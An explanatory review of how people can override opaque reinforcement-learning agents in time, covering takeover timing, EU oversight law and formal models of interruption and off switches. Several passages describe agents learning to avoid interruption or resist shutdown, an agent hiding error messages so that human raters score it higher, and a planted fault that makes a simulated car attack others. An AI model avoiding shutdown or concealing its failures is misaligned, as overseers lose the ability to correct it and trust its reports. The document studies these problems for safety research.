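# Human override of reinforcement learning agents whose policies cannot be read

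## What it takes to override a learning agent in time

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. A program, the agent, observes a situation, acts, and receives a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, the actions that lead to higher scores become more likely. Engineers have used RL for board games, robots, recommender systems and driving. Training produces a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. In most modern systems the policy is stored in a neural network, and researchers call it opaque because a person cannot interpret the network's parameters by looking at them.

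Someone may still have to watch the agent at work and step in when it is about to do harm. An override is any human act that replaces the agent's choice, and the overseer is the person who can make one. The overseer cannot read the agent's policy, so they have to judge the agent from the outside and do so in time to prevent the harm.

### A car with one bad lane

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, studied whether people can learn when to take over from a self-driving car. They simulated a car on a four-lane highway that drives well in three lanes and badly in the leftmost one. A thoroughly trained policy drove in the three lanes, and a crude one took over in the leftmost lane, where it either always accelerated or always slowed down, whatever the traffic. The flaw is artificial, and a real one may not follow the lane markings.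 But it is realistic that a passenger who has only seen the car in its good lanes would have seen no sign of trouble.

The state is the car's lane and speed and the positions of the other cars at one moment. An action is something the car can do next, such as changing lane, speeding up, slowing down or carrying on. The reward is the number the agent receives after each action. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical rule for a three-lane road: 1.0 for driving in the rightmost lane, 0.75 in the middle, 0.5 on the left, and -1.0 for hitting another car. The policy maps each state to an action. The value function gives the total future reward expected from a state, or from an action taken in that state.

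*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, draws the line between the last two quantities this way: reward measures performance now, value measures it over the long run, and an effective agent chooses by value. Menkes and colleagues write the value of a state *s* under a policy π as

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^{2}R_{t+3}+\dots \mid s_t=s\right]$$

where each *R* is a reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

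The three-lane rewards illustrate how this affects behaviour. Suppose γ is 0.9, a crash ends the drive, and a stalled truck blocks the right lane two steps ahead. Staying right earns 1, then 1, then minus 1, which is worth 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 1.09. Moving to the middle lane and staying there earns 0.75 at every step, which is worth 7.5. So the car leaves the right lane, despite its higher reward per step, before the passenger has seen the truck.

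### What an opaque policy hides

The overseer needs to know what the car will do over the next several seconds. Running the network on the current state gives only the next action, which covers a fraction of a second. Later actions depend on what other drivers do and how the policy responds. One option is to forecast the car's path and display it. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five students saw the agent's predicted trajectory on a screen and were told to intervene only when it looked unsafe, illegal or contrary to what they wanted. This approach depends on the forecast being right.

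Knowing the written reward rule is not enough to know what an agent is pursuing. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the agent's goal as the policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards, but the reward rule can fail to capture what its writers meant. In the three-lane example, the stated task is to reach the end of the highway as fast as possible without a crash, while the listed rewards are for lane position. The policy also depends on what happened during training. One car may keep right because the right lane earns the most reward, and another because that lane happened to be empty throughout training, yet the two drive identically until the traffic changes.

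An overseer also needs to know where the agent is unreliable. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a simulated car with a planted fault. The car drives normally until it is in lane 2 and above another car on the display, when a second policy takes over and tries to hit other vehicles. Someone who watched for an hour without the trigger occurring would see only good driving. A predicted path would not help much either until the trigger had fired. Weak spots can also arise without anyone planting them. An agent that earns the least reward on the left will seldom go there, so it may get little practice there.

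A hand-written controller is easier to inspect. If its code contains the line "when the gap to the car ahead falls below two seconds, brake", an engineer can read the line, check which lanes it covers and predict the failure before anyone drives. A network has no such line, because the same parameters contribute to its behaviour in every lane. Menkes and colleagues argue that RL agents in particular are hard to understand because the number of possible states is very large and each decision depends on long-term outcomes. The second reason matters more to an overseer. Odd behaviour is the overseer's main clue that something is wrong, but it is a poor clue when an agent is trained on long-run reward, because an action chosen for its effect ten steps later may look odd now and be correct, like the move away from the unseen truck.

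Tools for inspecting networks do not easily fill the gap. The survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers designed most current tools without the principles of RL in mind. A heatmap can mark which parts of the camera picture influenced the output. But it describes only one state and leaves out the other available actions and the reward the agent expected from each, so the viewer still does not know why the car braked. RL policies and conventional software differ in readability only by degree. Old control software can grow too large for anyone to fully understand, and an RL policy small enough to fit in a table is readable.

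### Four steps against a clock

An override takes four steps. The overseer notices that something may be wrong, judges whether the agent will deal with it, decides whether and how to intervene, and acts. The time budget is the time available before an override can no longer prevent the harm, and the override works only if

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{judge}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}}<T_{\text{budget}}$$

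The budget runs out before the crash does, because brakes need time too. Here is an invented case. The car moves into its bad lane at 30 metres per second, 80 metres behind a van doing 20. It should slow down and it does not. The gap closes at 10 metres per second, so the collision is 8 seconds away. Firm braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres of that gap to bring the car down to the van's speed, so the last useful moment to brake comes after 7 seconds. Two overseers face the same 7 seconds:

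| Step | Knows the left lane is bad | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1.0 s | 3.5 s |
| Judge | 0.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Decide | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Act | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Total | 3.0 s | 7.5 s |

For the informed overseer the lane change is itself the warning. The other one sees a lane change like dozens before it, then a gap that is shrinking the way gaps shrink just before this car brakes. When it starts to look too small there is still a respectable reason to wait, since the car has always braked so far. Both people decide and move equally fast. The uninformed one brakes half a second late and hits the van at a closing speed of about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. (The figures are made up to show the mechanism; driving-simulator experiments measure real takeover times.)

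The uninformed overseer could avoid this by grabbing the wheel at every move to the left. In a car with no bad lane, that would mean many needless interventions, and there would soon be little point in having the agent. Menkes and colleagues likewise write that a person who cannot predict the agent's actions may intervene too little or needlessly.

People also intervene late for reasons unrelated to their reflexes. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, list three: the overseer is distracted, each error is too small to see until several have piled up, or the overseer has come to trust the agent and waits for it to recover. They model this with a threshold, α. The person steps in once the errors within a recent window of time add up to more than α, so one grave error can trigger an override at once, while a slow drift takes much longer. α is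 higher for a distracted overseer than for an attentive one.

In their simulations they raise α as the policy improves, assuming that people relax when an agent does well. This assumption is plausible, and it implies that the better an agent usually drives, the later the override comes when it drives badly. They also noticed unplanned delays when their human experts supervised simulated agents. The experts sometimes failed to react in time, sometimes watched a mistake develop in the hope that the agent would recover, and in some cases took control too late to prevent a crash. These are remarks from data collection, not a measured rate, but they place the delay in noticing and judging, as the invented timeline does.

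### Kinds of override, and ways to make them easier

Blocking is the smallest intervention. The overseer vetoes one action, such as a move into the left lane, and the agent goes on driving with its policy unchanged, so it may well choose the same move again a second later. The overseer has to anticipate the action and veto it before the agent takes it.

In a takeover, the person drives for a while and may then hand control back. This gets the car through a difficult stretch, provided the person can drive and knows the situation well enough to take over without time to prepare. Stopping the agent takes less skill, but its safety depends more on the surroundings. A warehouse robot that freezes is usually safe, while a car that freezes in the left lane of a highway endangers the drivers behind it.

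A correction is an override that is also recorded and used for training. *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes an early example, in which 40 people with no previous experience of the task guided a driving agent in real time while it trained. Corrections have a later benefit than other kinds of override because they improve later drives, but their timing still matters. Zhu and colleagues give the case of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes control just before the impact, the agent learns to avoid trees but may not learn to avoid the original error of leaving the path.

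Researchers have proposed five broad remedies, each of which works on a different part of the timing condition. Explanations of the agent's behaviour, given beforehand or at the time, should help the overseer notice and judge problems faster. Requests for help let the agent pause and call the overseer, who no longer has to spot the problem alone. A learned blocker is a second model that trains on people's past interventions and then intervenes in their place, at machine speed. Readable or editable policies would let an engineer find a fault, and perhaps repair it, before the agent is put to use. The last remedy gives the overseer more time, without requiring faster reactions, through lower speeds, longer gaps and actions that someone can still undo.

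### People in the loop from the start

Retzlaff and colleagues would involve people long before the moment of override. They hold that RL is "fundamentally" a human-in-the-loop method, in which people take part throughout, even when the finished agent works on its own. They divide the work into four phases. During development, specialists define the states, the actions and the reward. During learning, people who know the field give feedback and demonstrations, and may forbid certain actions. During evaluation, both groups test the policy and decide whether it is ready. During deployment, users interact with the agent.

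Part of this is true almost by definition, since somebody always writes the reward, but that alone doesn't help the passenger behind the van. Evaluation helps because testers don't have to act within seconds. A tester can spend a week discovering that the left lane is bad and pass the finding on, and the faster column of the table then applies to the overseer on the road. According to the survey, this help is limited because simulations always leave out some of the real world, so a policy that passed its tests can still fail outside them.

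They consider deployment the most demanding phase, because an explanation there has to be accurate, simple and immediate at once. In an autonomous car, an explanation that arrives several seconds late comes after the overseer should have acted. They found few existing methods fit for that use. Their own suggestions are modest and mostly borrowed from ordinary machines, such as a warning light that comes on when the agent's uncertainty passes a threshold, or a display of the action it intends to take. For training, they also cite an agent that moves more slowly when it is unsure. They want the agent to ask for help only when necessary, since one that relies on its overseer too often is not much use in the field.

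### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, whether or not they use RL. Under the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

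The article then lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

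That is a fair description of what the overseer of the highway car needs, except that no clause mentions time. A system might have a working stop button but give nobody enough time to press it. Whether such a system counts as "effectively" overseen will depend on how the authorities test it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, expects the tests to range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. Finding out whether people reach the button in time takes an experiment with them, since a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

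The duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The lawmakers said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

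The Act now applies less directly to robots. The Omnibus moved AI-enabled machinery out of the Act's main regime and into the EU's machinery regulation, and obliges the Commission to write matching requirements there that apply by 2 August 2028. Road vehicles already had their own approval rules, so Article 14 applies to self-driving cars only indirectly.

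## What the formal models say about when to step in

A legal duty to let people intervene doesn't specify when they should. Several research groups have tried to work this out mathematically. Their models differ mainly in how much the overseer knows about the agent and in whether the overseer or the agent moves first.

### Blocking actions without knowing the agent

The model that requires the least knowledge of the agent treats it as a black box. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) put a program between the agent and its environment that lets a person change the states the agent observes, the rewards it receives, or the actions that reach the environment. The person does not need to know how the agent learns, so the same setup works with any agent.

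One example is a grid with lava pits. A person checks each move the agent proposes, and harmless moves go through. If a move leads into lava, the program blocks it, leaves the agent on the same square and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent becomes less likely to try that move again. It observes only the large penalty and that it has not moved, and gets no signal that a person was involved.

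The person doesn't need perfect knowledge of the environment either. Suppose they can estimate the value of every action to within β, and they block any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate. They never block the best action, because they underestimate it by at most β and overestimate any other action by at most β. Any action they allow is at most 4β worse than the best, because the 2β margin is added to an error of up to β in each of the two estimates.

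Abel and colleagues state that bound for the value of the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only one action at a time and assumes that every later action is optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that loses 4β at every step can lose 40β in total.

Still, the result shows that blocking bad actions depends more on knowing the road than on knowing the agent. A passenger can see that accelerating towards a van is a bad idea whatever policy produced it. But the passenger has to check every action before it takes effect, perhaps several times a second. Abel and colleagues thought this was too much work for real people, and in their experiments a program written by someone who knew the task acted as the overseer.

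### Taking over for a while

A takeover covers many actions at once, so the person has to compare their own driving over the next stretch with the agent's. Menkes and colleagues, whose car with one bad lane appeared earlier, define this choice formally. They extend the usual RL setup with a takeover cost *c*, a takeover length *h*, and fixed policies for the agent and the human. At every step, the person sees the current state and may take over. If they do, they incur *c* and their own policy controls the car for *h* steps.

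Let *V*(*s*) be the value of state *s* when the person uses the best possible takeover rule. It is the larger of two quantities:

$$V_{\text{continue}}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\text{agent}}\left[R_{t+1}+\gamma V(s_{t+1})\right]$$

$$V_{\text{takeover}}(s)=-c+\mathbb{E}^{\text{human}}\left[R_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{h-1}R_{t+h}+\gamma^{h}V(s_{t+h})\right]$$

The person should take over when the lower line is larger. If someone knows both policies and how the traffic behaves, deciding when to take over is an ordinary planning problem. Menkes and colleagues point out that existing methods can solve it by treating the whole takeover as one long action.

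Nobody can work out the upper line without the agent's policy, because that line depends on what the agent will do now and, through *V*, in every state it might reach later. A passenger who has seen only the three good lanes can't tell whether the best rule is to leave the car alone or to take over as soon as it moves left, however well they know the road, the takeover cost and their own driving ability. Menkes and colleagues try to reduce this uncertainty by showing people clips of the agent beforehand, and leave the problem of how to act under it to future research.

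The model also makes the overseer's job easier by having a takeover begin the moment the person chooses it. In the model, there is therefore no takeover time, and nobody takes over too late.

### What misses, false alarms and delay cost

An invented example shows how much these two simplifications matter. An agent passes through a long series of decision points and would fail at 5% of them. A failure costs 100. A takeover costs 10 whether or not it was needed, and it always prevents the failure if it comes in time. These are the average costs per decision point for five overseers:

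| Overseer | Needed takeovers | False alarms | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never steps in | 0 | 0 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 5 |
| Always steps in | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Has perfect foresight | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Catches 80% of failures, with false alarms at 10% of safe points | 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 | 0.095 × 10 = 0.95 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 2.35 |
| The same, but half the catches come too late | 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 | 0.095 × 10 = 0.95 | 0.03 × 100 = 3 | 4.35 |

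A late takeover costs 110, because the person pays for both the takeover and the failure.

Suppose the fallible overseer's mistakes all come from being unable to predict the agent. Opacity then adds 2.35 − 0.5 = 1.85 to the loss per decision point, of which 0.95 comes from false alarms and 0.9 from missed failures (1 for the failures, less 0.1 for the takeovers that never happened). Delay adds another 2, slightly more than opacity with these numbers. Compared with having no overseer, perfect foresight reduces the loss by 4.5, the fallible overseer reduces it by 2.65, and the fallible overseer who is also late reduces it by only 0.65.

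The costs also give a rule for when to act. A takeover is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 10/100, or 10%. Before any warning sign the chance is 5%, so the person should wait. When the fallible overseer becomes alarmed, the chance is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. They are right to take over, even though about seven in ten of their takeovers turn out to be unnecessary. Someone reviewing the record might well wrongly conclude that this person is too nervous.

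Delay raises the threshold for taking over. If half of all catches come too late, a takeover prevents only half of the failures it is meant to prevent, and the threshold doubles to 20%. If more than about two thirds come too late, the total rises above 5 and the agent would do better with no overseer.

Improving the agent can also make an overseer do more harm than good. If the failure rate falls from 5% to 1% and the overseer's skill stays the same, the expected loss without an overseer is 1. With the fallible but punctual overseer it is 1.27, made up of 0.08 for needed takeovers, 0.99 for false alarms and 0.2 for missed failures. The overseer has far fewer failures to prevent but nearly as many safe points at which to interrupt unnecessarily. So an overseer who was useful for one version of an agent may be a burden for the next, unless they learn to interrupt it less.

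### When the agent decides whether to ask

A person who can't tell when to step in might leave that decision to the agent. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model this with two players who choose at the same time. The agent either plays (acts on its own) or asks, and the person either trusts or oversees.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The agent's action goes ahead | The agent's action goes ahead |
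| Agent asks | The agent's action goes ahead | The person may replace the action or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, a person cannot override an agent that acts without asking, even while watching it. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible. The model therefore has no ordinary stop button, and safety depends on the agent asking when it should.

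Their main theorem is about an agent that switches from asking to playing in one state. If the switch does not lower the agent's own value, it does not lower the person's value either. For this to hold, the game has to be a Markov potential game, which means that each player's value splits into a shared part Φ and a private part that the player's own policy cannot affect:

$$V^{\text{agent}}=\Phi+U^{\text{agent}}(\pi_{\text{person}}),\qquad V^{\text{person}}=\Phi+U^{\text{person}}(\pi_{\text{agent}})$$

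It also requires the ask-burden assumption that the private part of the person's payoff does not fall when the agent asks less. This excludes people who benefit from being asked, such as a consultant paid per question.

The proof is that the agent's private part stays the same when it switches, so any gain it makes must come from Φ. The person shares Φ, and their private part doesn't fall, so they cannot lose.

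The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, but the theorem is then nearly a truism, since whatever is good for one is good for the other. Overman and Bayati also prove versions for interests that match only roughly. If each player's reward differs from a common reward by up to κ per step, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). This limit can be large. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 it is 40, while a step into lava in their grid experiment, which uses the same γ, carries a penalty of 50.

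A different gap in the guarantee appears when the agent misjudges its own competence. Suppose the agent and the person share all the costs from the invented example, so that both conditions hold exactly. In some state the agent would fail 30% of the time, but it estimates 5%. Playing has an average cost of 30, while asking and being overridden costs 10. The agent compares its own estimate of 5 with 10 and plays, leaving the person 20 worse off on average and unable to prevent it. The theorem still holds, because it covers only switches that actually improve the agent's value, and this one only seemed to. The guarantee therefore protects people from an agent whose interests diverge from theirs but not from one that is wrong about what it can do, which is the more pressing danger for an overseer worried about a bad lane.

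In the experiments, practice corrected such mistakes. The grid agent had already learned an efficient route when the experimenters added lava across it. It then learned where to ask for help through thousands of rounds of simulated trial and error, and unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds. In a harder test, one language model carried out office-style tasks with software tools while another played the human. After training, the acting model asked for help at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. Both tests let the agent fail many times without real harm, and the experimenters built the office tasks so that a request for help always led to a safe result if the overseer took it up.

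### Learning when to ask without failing first

An agent that cannot risk learning from failure needs another way to know when to ask for help. For example, it may face two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can find out which is which only by trying one, and it cannot undo that choice.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent consult a mentor, and define a catastrophe as an error that nobody can repair. The paper shows that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough that the agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless, the agent can bring both how often it asks and how much less safe it is than the mentor down towards zero over a long enough run.

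Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward. They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the mentor would take some action in state *s*′, then taking it in a nearby state *s* is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in *s* itself:

$$\left|\mu(s,\pi^{m}(s))-\mu(s,\pi^{m}(s'))\right|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

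Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, π<sup>m</sup> is the mentor's policy and *L* is a constant. The agent keeps a list of states in which it asked the mentor because the state was unfamiliar, along with the mentor's action in each. In each new state, it works out its default action, then finds the nearest state on the list in which the mentor took that action. If the distance is below a threshold, the agent takes its default action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the state and action to the list.

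This addresses part of the problem of misjudged competence, because the agent only has to check whether someone has approved this action in a similar place, rather than estimate its own ability. Having driven in the left lane a hundred times without advice does not count as approval.

But the number of requests may be large. The upper limit grows with the number of decisions *T* as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

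where *n* is the number of dimensions that describe a state. For a million decisions, and leaving out constant factors, that is about 32,000 requests when *n* is 1 and about 530,000 when *n* is 10. A highway scene with the positions of half a dozen cars has more than ten dimensions. These are worst cases, and a real agent might do much better, but they show why a theorem that requests become rare "in the limit" may be little comfort to the person answering them.

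The agent also needs a sensible measure of distance between situations, which the researchers admit is hard to define. A car in the left lane differs from one in the middle lane by a single number. If the measure gives that number little weight, the bad lane looks familiar and the agent won't ask for help. In the model, the mentor always answers before the agent has to act, so limited time is not a factor. That suits a surgical robot that can pause better than it suits a car travelling at 30 metres per second.

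### What interruptions teach an agent

In the cases so far, stepping in did not change how the agent behaves later, but it can when the agent is still learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing for the outdoor job. That job is now worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort.

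*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that the technical challenge is training an agent that does not learn to avoid the use of its kill switch, rather than installing the switch. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule.

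Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms. Both keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each state, and after every step they move the latest estimate a little way towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, which is the forced one if a person interrupted the agent.

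In an example from Orseau and Armstrong's "Safely Interruptible Agents", an agent in state 1 can stay there for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to state 2 for a reward of 1 and keep earning 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. If someone interrupts the agent in state 2 at least half the time, each time forcing an action that earns 0, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa's estimates include the forced actions, so it learns to stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning's estimates leave them out, so it still moves. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by replacing the forced action in its update target with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

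The proofs for both algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover a crash that ends the drive. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for settings where mistakes can be permanent, but only for an idealised agent that no computer could run. The proofs also require the agent to ignore some presses of the stop button, because constant interruptions would stop it from exploring. It obeys each press with a probability that rises towards 1. Under one schedule that the proof allows, 1 − 1/log *t*, after a million steps about one press in fourteen still has no effect. The person can press again at the next step, but most people expect a stop button to work every time.

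They leave open whether the same can be done for policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. Many of today's deep RL systems use such methods.

### Why an agent might leave its off switch alone

A learner like the warehouse robot avoids interruptions only after experiencing them, but an agent that plans ahead could predict that it will earn no reward once someone switches it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when such an agent would still leave the switch working.

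In the off-switch game, a robot considers an action but is uncertain of its value to a human, *U*. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot gives a 90% chance to *U* = 10 and a 10% chance to *U* = −40. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 4 = 5. If the human always judges correctly, waiting has an expected value of 9, which is 4 higher, because the human stops the action exactly when it is bad.

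In general, with a human who always judges correctly, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta=\min\left\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\right\}$$

If the human makes no errors, the robot never loses by waiting for the human's decision, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain, it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error makes waiting the worse choice.

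Human error matters for an uncertain robot too. If the human in the example makes the wrong call with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 9 − 13*q*. That beats the 5 from acting at once only when *q* is below about 31%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch would be a mistake. People make more wrong calls when they can't read an agent's policy, so the agent has less reason to preserve the off switch in the very cases where they need one because the policy is unreadable.

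The condition on uncertainty is also hard to meet in practice. An ordinary RL agent takes its reward function as given. Giving it several possible reward functions isn't enough, because if it can't learn more about which is right, it behaves exactly as if it had their average. Designers must build the agent to treat the human's decision as evidence about what is valuable. Even then, the gain from waiting shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes more certain.

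Later work examines the other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which chance sets the action's value and only the human knows it. Assuming that the human knows the value is a large assumption. According to Overman and Bayati, Garber and colleagues dropped it in 2025 and found that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. Overman and Bayati also report that Nayebi, in the same year, got agents to accept correction by ranking their objectives in strict order, without any uncertainty about preferences.

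### An overseer who sees only part of the situation

Private information causes problems even when nobody uses the off switch. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the paper's example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that depends on the driver. The person judging the agent sees only a log file, and the agent can hide error messages from it.

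| What happens | True value | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Driver installed, CUDA not attempted | 1 | Driver installed |
| CUDA installed as well | 11 | Both installed |
| CUDA fails, error visible | −4 | Driver installed, then an error |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | −4 − *r* | Driver installed |

The number *r* is the person's dislike of hidden errors. When the log shows only the driver, the person can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. If they give a hidden failure probability *p*, the log looks worth 1 − *p*(5 + *r*) to them. A visible failure looks like what it is, −4. So the person prefers the hidden failure whenever

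$$p<\frac{5}{5+r}$$

With *r* = 1, the limit is 83%. Someone who is 80% sure that the agent is hiding a failure still rates that log above an honest error message, because of the 20% chance that it isn't hiding one.

Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and a person puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. This person would correctly value the honest policy at 3.5, but would value the policy that hides its errors at 4.5 when it is worth only 3.0. Training on this person's judgements will therefore select the worse policy.

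More suspicion does not reliably help. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1. A person with 90% suspicion would value that at −4.4. The same person would correctly value attempting the installation with errors visible at −2.5, so training selects the attempt, even though its only benefit is to prove that the agent is hiding nothing.

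Lang and colleagues note one case in which the gap disappears: a person who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences could judge it correctly without seeing the log. They call this unrealistic, and for an opaque policy it clearly is. Knowledge of the policy was also what was missing from the takeover rule. The result probably applies to corrections too. An overseer who corrects only the errors they can see gives an agent a reason to reduce visible errors, which may or may not mean making fewer errors overall.

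### What the models take for granted about people

All of these results depend on assumptions about the overseer that cannot be verified by proof. The most important may be about which mistakes people make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible human who makes mistakes mainly when the stakes are low and almost never when they are high. The uninformed passenger in the car with the bad lane does the opposite, making their one serious mistake just before the collision. If real overseers are more like the passenger, an agent has less reason to defer to them than the model implies.

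The models also hold the overseer's skill constant. Zhu and colleagues assumed that people relax as an agent improves, and if they do, the catch rate in the invented example will fall below 80%. If it fell to 50% with the same false alarms, the loss per decision point would rise from 2.35 to 3.70. To find the true catch rate, experimenters would have to measure misses and false alarms together, over long sessions, with an agent that fails as rarely as the one people will supervise. A study in which the agent fails every minute would overstate the overseer's usefulness.

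The models also leave out the time an overseer needs to step in. Abel's overseer blocks an action before it takes effect, Plaut's mentor answers before the agent moves, and the takeover in Menkes's model is instantaneous. Experiments with people are needed to learn how they time their interventions, but Abel and colleagues used a program as the overseer, and Overman and Bayati used a language model.

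## Experiments in which people block or correct an agent while it learns

Abel and colleagues thought that checking every action was too much work for a person, but in *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had people do it for just long enough to train a program to take over. They kept Abel's black-box arrangement and wanted an agent to learn a task without causing a single disaster, even at the start. Ordinary RL can't do this, because an agent finds out that an action is disastrous only by trying it or something like it.

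### Four and a half hours of Atari

The agents played Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. An agent's death in an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers designated certain events as disasters. Saunders and Sastry acted as the overseers themselves. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a disastrous action, the person blocked it, a safe action went to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty. The software recorded each situation, the proposed action, and whether the person had blocked it.

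The researchers then paused the game and used this record to train a blocker, an image-recognition network that predicts from the screen and the proposed action whether the person would have stepped in. The blocker then replaced the person, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The blocker scores each action, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which it blocks. A lower cut-off means fewer misses but more false alarms. Saunders and colleagues wanted no misses, so their method starts with a very low cut-off and raises it only until the agent is free enough to learn the game.

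| Game | Declared disaster | Without oversight | With person, then blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 disasters | None |
| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 disasters | None |
| Road Runner | Agent loses a life on level 1 | 0.005 deaths per frame | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

The agents in Pong and Space Invaders still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the agent's death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, a large improvement that still fell short of the researchers' goal.

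The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. So a person can supervise one agent and reuse the resulting blocker on others, at least when the disaster looks the same for every agent.

A player can avoid any of these disasters at the last moment, which made the overseer's job much easier. If the paddle is about to enter the forbidden zone, for example, moving it up is enough. But the mistake that loses a point in Pong may come hundreds of frames earlier, and by the end no action can prevent the loss. To prevent it, an overseer would have to play well and see the loss coming. Saunders and colleagues left such disasters out so that the overseer only had to recognise imminent trouble and know one action that averted it.

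They note that driving has disasters of both kinds, and expect their scheme to be more useful for the avoidable ones. The car behind the van is an example of the harder kind, because braking in the last second before impact is too late. The Atari overseers also worked with a slowed game and had simple judgments to make. The experiment therefore tests whether a machine can copy a person's blocks, but gives little evidence about whether a person can block in time.

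### How the agent got past the first blocker

The Road Runner result took two attempts. In this game the player runs from a coyote, and RL agents are known to learn to die at exactly the right moment to repeat part of level 1, where points are easier to get than on level 2. An agent could therefore earn more reward by dying, which the blocker was meant to prevent.

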